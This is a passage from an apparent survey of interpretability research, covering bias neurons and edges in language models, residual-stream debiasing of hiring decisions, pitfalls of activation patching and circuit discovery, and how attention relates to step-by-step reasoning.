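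Gamboa and colleagues took the top 500 bias neurons for each language and found that any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. This is far above chance, which would give about 0.1% in Llama, but a search with English prompts would still miss most of the top neurons for the other languages. English and Chinese shared the most, and pairs that included Filipino shared few. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that models represent biases more similarly in languages with a lot of training text. But the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while the others covered seven kinds of bias, which could explain some of the gap.

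The location of bias neurons also varied with the kind of bias. Most of Llama's were in its last two layers, but those for disability bias were mostly in early layers. A developer who edits only the last layers could therefore leave some biases largely untouched.

### Localized, unstable and entangled

Some researchers trace the connections between components, called edges, instead of the components. An edge might run from an MLP layer to a head in the next layer. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, traced edges to study how models treat "us" and "them". One of their 660 prompts is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They took the likely next words, added up the probabilities of those that people rate as happy, and subtracted the probabilities of those that people rate as unhappy.

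They then used gradients to estimate how much this number would change if an edge carried a value from an altered prompt. One kind of altered prompt replaced "liberals" with "abc", and the other replaced "We" with "They". They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by this estimate. A different experiment with these rankings supports each word in the paper's title.

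Bias is **localized** if a small share of the edges accounts for much of it. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, removing the top 5% of edges reduced the attribution score by at least 90%, but the edges had been ranked by that same score. Prama and colleagues also measured bias with only the 30 highest-ranked edges kept. In their main setting, the result differed from the full model's value by 61% to 86% of that value, so most of the signal was missing. Recovering even a small part of it with 30 edges out of tens or hundreds of thousands suggests some concentration, but not that those 30 edges are the whole mechanism.

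The ranking of edges can be unstable under further training. Prama and colleagues compared each model's top 300 edges before and after training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. GPT-2 small kept 92% of the edges for positive statements about "us", but Llama-2-7B kept only 2%. After training designed to reduce the bias, GPT-2 small kept 98% of these edges and Llama-3-8B kept none. An edge that matters in one version of a model may therefore be a poor target in the next. However, if many edges have similar scores, small changes could replace most of the top 300 without changing the mechanism much. Ranking the edges of one unchanged model separately on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the instability is noise.

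**Entangled** means the edges also support general language ability. The evidence comes from comparing the effect of patching the top 1% of edges with that of patching the same number of random edges. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Fall in bias, top edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, top edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
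|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

Patching the top edges affected the bias two to four times as much as patching random ones, so the ranking was relevant to the bias. But patching random edges hurt performance on HellaSwag about as much. The damage therefore shows that replacing so many connections at once breaks a model, rather than that the biased edges are specially linked to its general abilities. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by at least several hundred in every case, and by about 100,000 when Prama and colleagues patched Llama-3's top edges. A model in that state hardly produces language, so they rightly do not present the method as a way to remove bias.

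### Directions in the residual stream

A model can also represent a concept as a direction, which involves many entries of a vector. To find a direction for gender, a researcher averages the model's internal vectors over texts about women, does the same for texts about men, and subtracts one average from the other. A vector's position along this direction, called its projection, indicates how closely it resembles either group in this respect.

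Suppose each vector has two entries and the direction is the first entry, which averages 4 for one group and 1 for the other. A position with the vector (5, 2) resembles the first group. Subtracting the projection gives (0, 2), which removes the information but leaves a value outside the normal range. Moving the projection to the midpoint between the group averages gives (2.5, 2), which is neutral and closer to what the model usually processes. In either case, a later head may attend to the position as before but copy different information from it.

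In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the midpoint method to hiring decisions. In early tests, setting the projections to zero had left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law. In simple tests, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The difference in interview rates reached 12%. Where bias appeared, it consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A benchmark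 that tests only for traditional stereotypes could miss this bias.

The prompts still contained the anti-bias instructions, so their success in the simple tests had depended on the setting. Karvonen and Marks argue that a model still represents the information it is instructed not to use, and that no wording can cover every combination of job, company and candidate. Some combinations of details changed the bias unpredictably. The comparison shows that the instructions are fragile, but not which step inside the model makes them fail.

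To change the models internally, they found directions for race and gender using short, artificial scenarios from an earlier dataset. They then shifted the projections onto those directions in every layer while the models read real CVs. The remaining bias was typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

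This is stronger evidence than the head-pruning studies provide, because the directions came from one dataset and the test used another. The method also worked when the CVs gave no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly white university, such as Georgetown or Emory. Removing names, the usual way to anonymise a CV, would not have prevented that bias. But an employer that uses a commercial model through an online service could not apply the method, because it would have no access to the internal values that the method edits.

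### Can a hidden bias be recovered?

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the gender direction out of word embeddings, so that a word like "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". The main objection, made in Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), is that this mostly hides the bias. "Nurse" remains close to other words associated with women, such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

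In an invented example, the vectors are (−1, 3) for "nurse", (−1, 2.8) for "receptionist" and (1, −3) for "captain", and the first entry is the component along the gender direction. Setting that entry to zero leaves 3, 2.8 and −3 in the second entry, which still separates "captain" from the other two.

Gonen and Goldberg tested Bolukbasi's embeddings and a second set, GN-GloVe, trained to keep gender information in a single entry of each vector that users could discard. They took the words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing, leaving out words like "mother" that have a gender by definition. A clustering program sorted 1,000 of these words into two groups without using their original associations. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original associations of 4,000 others.

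| Test | Bolukbasi, before | After debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions by the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the information was still there. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures the bias but does not determine it. They warn that a program for sorting CVs could still learn to favour men from associations between apparently neutral words.

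Later methods removed more. As Xu and colleagues explain, iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute and removes the direction it uses. LEACE, a later method that Karvonen and Marks describe, makes the groups' average vectors identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used.

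Removing linear information also does not guarantee fairer output. When Xu and colleagues applied INLP to newer models, Llama-3-8B's stereotype score for gender fell only from 72.3 to 68.2, and its score for race rose slightly. Nguyen and Tan (2025), whose work Karvonen and Marks summarise, erased a set of directions for race from two small models. This roughly halved the bias, but the reduction did not carry over well to prompts with a different format.

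The hiring experiment is more encouraging, because the bias in the models' decisions nearly disappeared even with new prompts and indirect clues. But fairer decisions do not prove that the models have lost the information behind the bias. Shifting one direction per attribute in each layer can leave traces of the attribute in other directions, as happened with the word embeddings. Those traces matter only if the model uses them. A classifier might recover race from an edited model whose decisions no longer depend on it, just as the probes of Pearman and colleagues could read an answer from layers that may not have caused it. Further training or a different task could still make the model use that information again.

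## Can tests that alter a component also mislead?

Researchers who alter a component can measure its effect on the output instead of inferring it from an attention map. This answers the main objection to attention maps, but the result still depends on what the researchers alter, how they alter it and what they measure. These choices can make an unimportant component look important, or hide one that matters.

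### Noise, swaps and the choice of measure

In activation patching, some researchers swap a word for a similar one, as Vig and colleagues did with "nurse" and "man". Others add noise to the word's embedding, as Xu and colleagues did with "girls" and "boys". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on tasks that other researchers had already analysed.

On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", researchers restored MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the landmark's name. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With word swaps, the peak almost disappeared, and it was two to five times lower across the settings they tried. In some arithmetic tasks, however, swaps gave the sharper peak, so noise does not always exaggerate the effect.

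They also repeated the search for the heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They altered only the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified were detected when the measure was the probability of "Mary".

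| Role of the heads | Heads identified earlier | Detected with swaps | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads that steer the name movers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods missed most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda altered "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant found all three. Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the heads it can detect depend on which tokens are altered.

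Noise may also disturb the mechanism itself. On normal prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average. After a swap they behaved the same way with the two names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the four steering heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but recovered only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that earlier results based on noise are wrong. Xu and colleagues could check their comparison of MLP and attention layers by exchanging "girls" and "boys" instead of adding noise.

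The choice of measure also matters, because a probability cannot fall below zero. After a swap, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03 on average, so a head that works against "Mary" could lower it by at most 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of 0.027. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, did reveal the head. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, many components held a stereotype back, and a test that measures probability could miss such components for the same reason.

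Patching several neighbouring layers at once can also distort the results. In GPT-2 XL, patching three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a peak measures the layers' joint effect and doesn't show that the middle layer is responsible for it.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, measuring effects with logit differences, trying several choices of token, and patching single layers first. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and only patches that restore normal values while the model processes an altered prompt.

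### Components that compensate

Ablating an important head can make it look unimportant if other heads compensate for its loss, as backup heads do for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. In a hypothetical case, head B contributes little until head A is removed, then takes over much of A's function.

| Heads removed | A adds to the lead of "Mary" | B adds | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
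| A | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the lead by only 0.4, although A normally supplies 2.0 of it. Kadem and Zheng describe a related problem in which two heads always do the same job, so removing either one seems harmless but removing both does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence from McGrath and colleagues that backup behaviour also hides important components in large language models when researchers replace a component's whole output.

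One remedy is path patching, which measures only A's direct contribution and so would give the full 2.0. Another is to remove heads in combination, usually from a shortlist to keep the number of tests manageable.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) took shortlists of five heads and removed all 31 possible combinations. The losses are measured in nats, a unit of log probability, and losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. On questions about digits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the losses from removing each head separately add up to 0.63 nats, but removing all five together caused a loss of 0.55. Backup heads would make the joint loss larger than the sum.

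That doesn't rule out backups elsewhere in the model. Quirke's shortlist ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, and a backup head ranks low on that measure. In the invented example, the damage from removing B is only 0.2, so B might be left off the list. A developer who removes a "biased" head and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the head doesn't contribute to the stereotype.

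### Routes the model does not normally use

A patch can also succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this for patches along a single direction, which change only a vector's projection onto that direction.

They built a tiny network that takes in a number x and sets three hidden units to x, 0 and x. It outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x and only the third unit carries x to it. The first unit also equals x but does not affect the output. The second unit could change the output but is 0 for every input. The table shows a run with input 1, patched with values from a run with input 5.

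| Patched from the other run | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The first and second units, in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| One direction, an equal mix of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch splits this difference between the units, adding 2 to each. The second unit becomes active for the first time and changes the output to 5. Someone who tried only this patch would conclude that the direction carries the input, although neither unit contributes anything in a normal run.

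Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of Mary-and-John prompts that differ only in which name comes first. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that represents the information. This method trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer.

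The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden vector have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions and patched again. For the residual stream, they removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. A fall of 100% in the table means the patch erased the correct name's lead.

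| What they patched | Fall in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right answer's lead, while patching one direction within it cut the lead by almost half. Most of that cut depended on dimensions that the model ignores. A direction in the residual stream kept its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a strong effect from a trained direction is poor evidence that the layer normally processes names.

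In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider such results real facts about how networks represent information. The group, which includes several developers of distributed alignment search, raises three main objections.

They first apply the test to the tiny network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the number. After removing the unread part of that direction, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining direction shorter than length 1. The definition of the patch requires length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length gives 5. With the same rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues had conceded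 that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components.

Wu and colleagues also take the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any structure, since their own searches on another task reach about 85%. They point out that the right name's lead can halve without changing the model's behaviour, as when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the leads here were much larger. On average the model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in that lead leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with an effect of that size would change the answer.

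The third objection concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model gave, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this training merely produces a direction that makes the model return the other prompt's answer. The objection does not apply to the name task, where the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates.

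Testing one component at a time can miss a role that several components share. Wu and colleagues patched along a trained direction in the attention output of layer 8 (counting from 0), and about 48% of the answers changed as intended. Patching along a direction in any single head of that layer changed none. A researcher who tested one head at a time and counted only changed answers would have missed the heads' combined effect.

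A developer can check a result by patching the whole component as well as the direction, removing the unread part, and testing on new prompts. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer than an MLP because every update at a position passes through it. This favours the method of Karvonen and Marks, who worked in the residual stream and took their directions from group averages rather than searching for directions that change the answer.

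A successful edit can also mislead about where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to an MLP's weights can alter a fact through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, whether or not that layer stores the fact. Xu and colleagues' successful edits to the last few layers therefore don't show that the bias was stored there.

### How much an estimate varies

Patching one component on one prompt gives the same result every time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated patching effects for every connection between components in GPT-2 small, using many versions of the Mary-and-John sentence. They found that the effects varied widely between prompts, and concluded that a component's importance depends on the prompt and the replacement value as well as on the component itself.

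Researchers usually want to find a circuit, the set of connections responsible for a behaviour in general. They average each connection's effect over a sample of prompts and keep the connections whose average is above a cutoff. Exact patching needs two runs per connection for each prompt, so most researchers use faster estimates based on gradients, which add their own errors.

Small errors can then change which connections pass the cutoff and enter the circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and the effect of each varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 prompts, the typical error in each average is 0.3/√100, or 0.03, which is three times the gap between them. If the cutoff allows only one of them into the circuit, repeating the test on new prompts could easily put the other in its place.

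Méloux and colleagues measured this by resampling the original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeating the whole search on each sample. They compared circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, would score 60/140, or 0.43. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the strength of added noise, and took medians instead of means. Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and publish each circuit with its stability.

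*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates problems that more data can fix from those it can't. A new estimation method, CEAP, substantially reduces the variation between samples of similar prompts. Rephrasing is harder to handle, because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. The paper suggests that no single circuit may explain a behaviour that people can express in countless ways. A circuit can also match the model well on average but badly on some individual prompts. The paper describes this mismatch as largely harmless and attributes it mostly to how researchers define the score.

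Resampling the professions prompts of Vig and colleagues would show how much a ranking of components depends on the chosen prompts, but not whether the ranking holds for wording outside their 17 sentence openings. Ranking the components separately for each opening would be a first check of how much the ranking depends on wording.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke asks what an intervention allows a researcher to claim, even when it is done carefully. He distinguishes four findings about an attention head:

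- Necessity means that removing the head damages a behaviour.
- Decodability means that a probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
- Same-prompt repair means that, after an ablation, restoring the head's normal output undoes the damage.
- Transfer means that moving the head's output to another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's task there.

Transfer is the only one that tests whether the head carries a reusable instruction such as "add". Quirke looked for all four in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

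The results for clock-time questions in Qwen looked promising. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop on any other type of question was 0.486 nats. Probes on the selected heads in Qwen identified the type of question with 77% to 91% accuracy, depending on the set of heads.

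The leading head, in the first layer, also passed the repair test. Restoring its normal output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. When all five heads were removed, restoring their outputs in the prompt repaired 72% of the damage. This evidence could easily lead a reader to conclude that the leading head signals whether to add or subtract time.

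In the transfer test, one prompt might ask for the time three hours after 2:00 and another for the time three hours before it, with answers of 5:00 and 11:00. If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should make 5:00 more likely. In Quirke's experiment, such patches raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4.

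The control moved the head's output between prompts that ask for the same operation but differ in other ways, so the patch couldn't change the operation. It still raised the log-probability of the answer to the prompt that supplied the patch by 1.338 nats, slightly more than the 1.209 in the real test. A rise of that size therefore doesn't require an instruction to add. Wrong answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely, which suggests that the patch carried over general context from the prompt that supplied it. The head might still carry some information about the operation, but the rise in the real test is no evidence for it.

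Other heads repaired their own damage almost completely but had little effect in a new prompt, or the wrong one.

| Model and task | Head (layer, head) | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the other prompt's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

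The same kind of control would also suit research on bias. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from "The nurse said that" into "The engineer said that", and "she" becomes more likely. Before concluding that the head carries a female stereotype, the researcher could copy the output from "The plumber said that" instead. If "she" rises just as much, the stereotype about nurses does not explain the effect. The mediation experiments on gender bias already patch between prompts, so this control would need few extra runs.

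Quirke's negative results also have limits. The full transfer test covers roughly 8 of the 15 model-task pairs. Each task has only 25 questions with fixed templates, and the results for attention heads mostly lack confidence intervals. Quirke is the sole author, and all three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests also moved only the output of selected heads, while the rest of the model still processed the second prompt's instruction. A head could therefore carry part of an instruction but be outweighed by the components that were not moved.

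Quirke checked whether the method can detect a transferable instruction by trying it where one was known to exist. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, as the prompts in the head experiments do.

Quirke also trained three small models to add and subtract. Only one formed a compact internal signal for the operation, and that signal was in the residual stream, not in an attention head. In that model, the intervention switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Neither check shows that the method would detect an instruction in a real model's head when the prompt specifies something else, so he does not treat the failed transfers as proof that no such instruction exists.

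## What can attention show about step-by-step reasoning?

Most of the experiments so far trace a single predicted word or a short answer. Many current models write dozens or hundreds of sentences before they answer, and a developer debugging one wants to know which sentences led to the answer. Attention can help with this, but "reasoning" can mean either the text a model writes or the computation inside it.

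### Written reasoning and internal computation

Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Internal computation is what the model's layers do each time it produces a token.

A model can take several steps internally without writing any of them down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found active features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes at once.

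In step-by-step reasoning, an earlier sentence can influence a later one only through attention heads, which carry information from it directly or through the text in between. But the vectors these heads copy from can hold results that the model never wrote down. Attention between written steps can therefore show which earlier steps a later one draws on, but not what information it takes from them or how the model uses that information.

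### Three ways to find the sentences that matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a response. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt or checking earlier work.

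Their first method, resampling, uses only the model's output. They ran the model 100 times from just before a sentence, so it could write a different one, and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. They then compared the two sets' distributions of final answers using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 90% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

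Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than those that recalled facts or calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. The two results are compatible, because a calculation may supply the number the model needs for its answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

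Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects another. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether one sentence makes another more or less likely.

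The second method uses attention. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread this attention widely, while others, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. They found receiver heads by calculating the kurtosis of these values for each head, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest. If one sentence in ten receives a weight of 0.10 and the other nine receive 0.01, the kurtosis is 8.1. If five receive 0.10 and five receive 0.01, it is 1.

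Receiver heads are fairly consistent. Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 highest-scoring heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads had an average correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Receiver heads attended most to sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and very little to calculations. This mostly matches the resampling results, except that checking sentences had relatively little effect on the final answer. A developer who relied on receiver heads alone would probably overestimate the importance of those sentences.

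To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues removed them and compared the model's accuracy on 32 problems with its accuracy after they removed other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the model had then lost more than a quarter of its heads. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long responses give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate. The experiment indicates that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but it doesn't show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to.

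The third method therefore blocks attention to a sentence. Bogdan and colleagues took a finished response, stopped every head in every layer from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. They call this a direct effect because the text in between stays the same. But the model's vectors for that text can still change, since they also lose access to the blocked sentence, so some of the measured effect may be indirect.

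### How far the three methods agree

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention from receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

Blocking and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 responses, and receiver heads and resampling in 18. Bogdan and colleagues call the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, given that the two measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. That is a fair description if it means the methods have something in common. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so the attention a sentence receives is a poor guide to its influence in any particular response.

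A sentence's position also affects its score. Later text divides its attention among more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But heads also tend to attend to nearby text, which raises those scores because all the text after a late sentence is close to it. Bogdan and colleagues saw no reason for the two effects to cancel out. They report that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated their findings, but they corrected for position only by ignoring the closest sentences.

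They repeated the resampling and the attention analysis on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the same types of sentence stood out. They reported results for the top 64 heads because the differences in attention were clearer than with the top 16. In the Qwen model, the sentences that received the most attention got 1.8 times as much from receiver heads as in the version without reasoning training. The Llama model showed no such difference, so the evidence that reasoning training creates this pattern is weak.

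### A worked example

Bogdan and colleagues also applied all three methods to one correct response. The problem asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

| Sentences | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 8–11 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits |
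| 12 | It should check this, perhaps for a leading zero |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal instead |
| 15–33 | The decimal value is 419,430 |
| 34–41 | This is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the number has 19 bits |
| 42–45 | This conflicts with the earlier answer of 20 |
| 46–63 | A second calculation also gives 19 |
| 64–66 | The difference may be due to leading zeros |

Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. One, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", led to the right answer. Another correctly gave the first digit as 0110, the fact that explains the right answer, but led to a wrong one.

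Receiver heads attended to sentences that began a calculation or stated an important result, and these sentences divided the response into blocks much like those in the table. Blocking attention revealed links between the blocks. Sentence 12 strongly affected sentences 43 and 66, and sentence 43 strongly affected sentence 65. Bogdan and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which the model doubts an answer, notices a conflict and resolves it.

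The interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so attention heads that copy earlier wording could also produce part of the link between them. The transcript is also less tidy than the account suggests, because the model returns to 20 bits after sentence 66 and writes in sentence 71, "So, which is correct?"

### Later uses of attention between steps

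*Thought Anchors* tested models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used attention from receiver heads to select anchor sentences in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series, and also found that many of them planned or reflected on the reasoning. Because the anchors were selected by attention, this is not an independent test of whether they influence the answer.

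*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about what characters in a story believe. Three PhD students marked the sentences needed to answer each of 100 questions. In 89% of cases, these sentences were among the three that received the most attention in the model's last layer while it reasoned and answered. The paper concludes that the model focuses on the same clues as people do.

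The 89% figure is more impressive if the stories are long. If one sentence is marked, three sentences chosen at random would include it 60% of the time in a five-sentence story, but only 15% of the time in a 20-sentence one. Agreement with people also shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Replacing a marked sentence and checking whether the answer changes would test whether the model relied on it.

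*Counting on Thinking* (2026) measured how selected heads in four Qwen and Gemma models attended to a series of letters when the models made a decision after thinking. It states that its comparisons between groups of trials do not test causal effects.

### Why did the head attend there?

Even if blocking shows that one sentence depends on another, it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that sentence. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain this either, because of how they built their attribution graphs.

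An attribution graph is a diagram of the features a model used on one prompt and how they influenced each other. To draw one, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons in the MLP layers with 30 million learned features, many of which they could interpret. They fixed the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. If a head gives a position a fixed weight of 0.6, doubling the value vector there doubles that position's contribution. They could therefore add up one feature's influence on another through all the heads. If the weights could vary, a feature might also change where a head attends, and its influence would no longer be a simple sum.

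The disadvantage is that the graph treats the attention weights as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues point out that, for many prompts, this explanation was the main thing a researcher needed.

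Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Queries and keys both come from the residual stream, so if the stream is a sum of features, each score is also a sum, with one term for every pair:

strength of feature i at the query position × strength of feature j at the key position × how strongly the head matches i with j

Other terms cover constants and anything the features don't capture. All the terms add up to the score, so a researcher can list the largest ones to see what made the head attend where it did.

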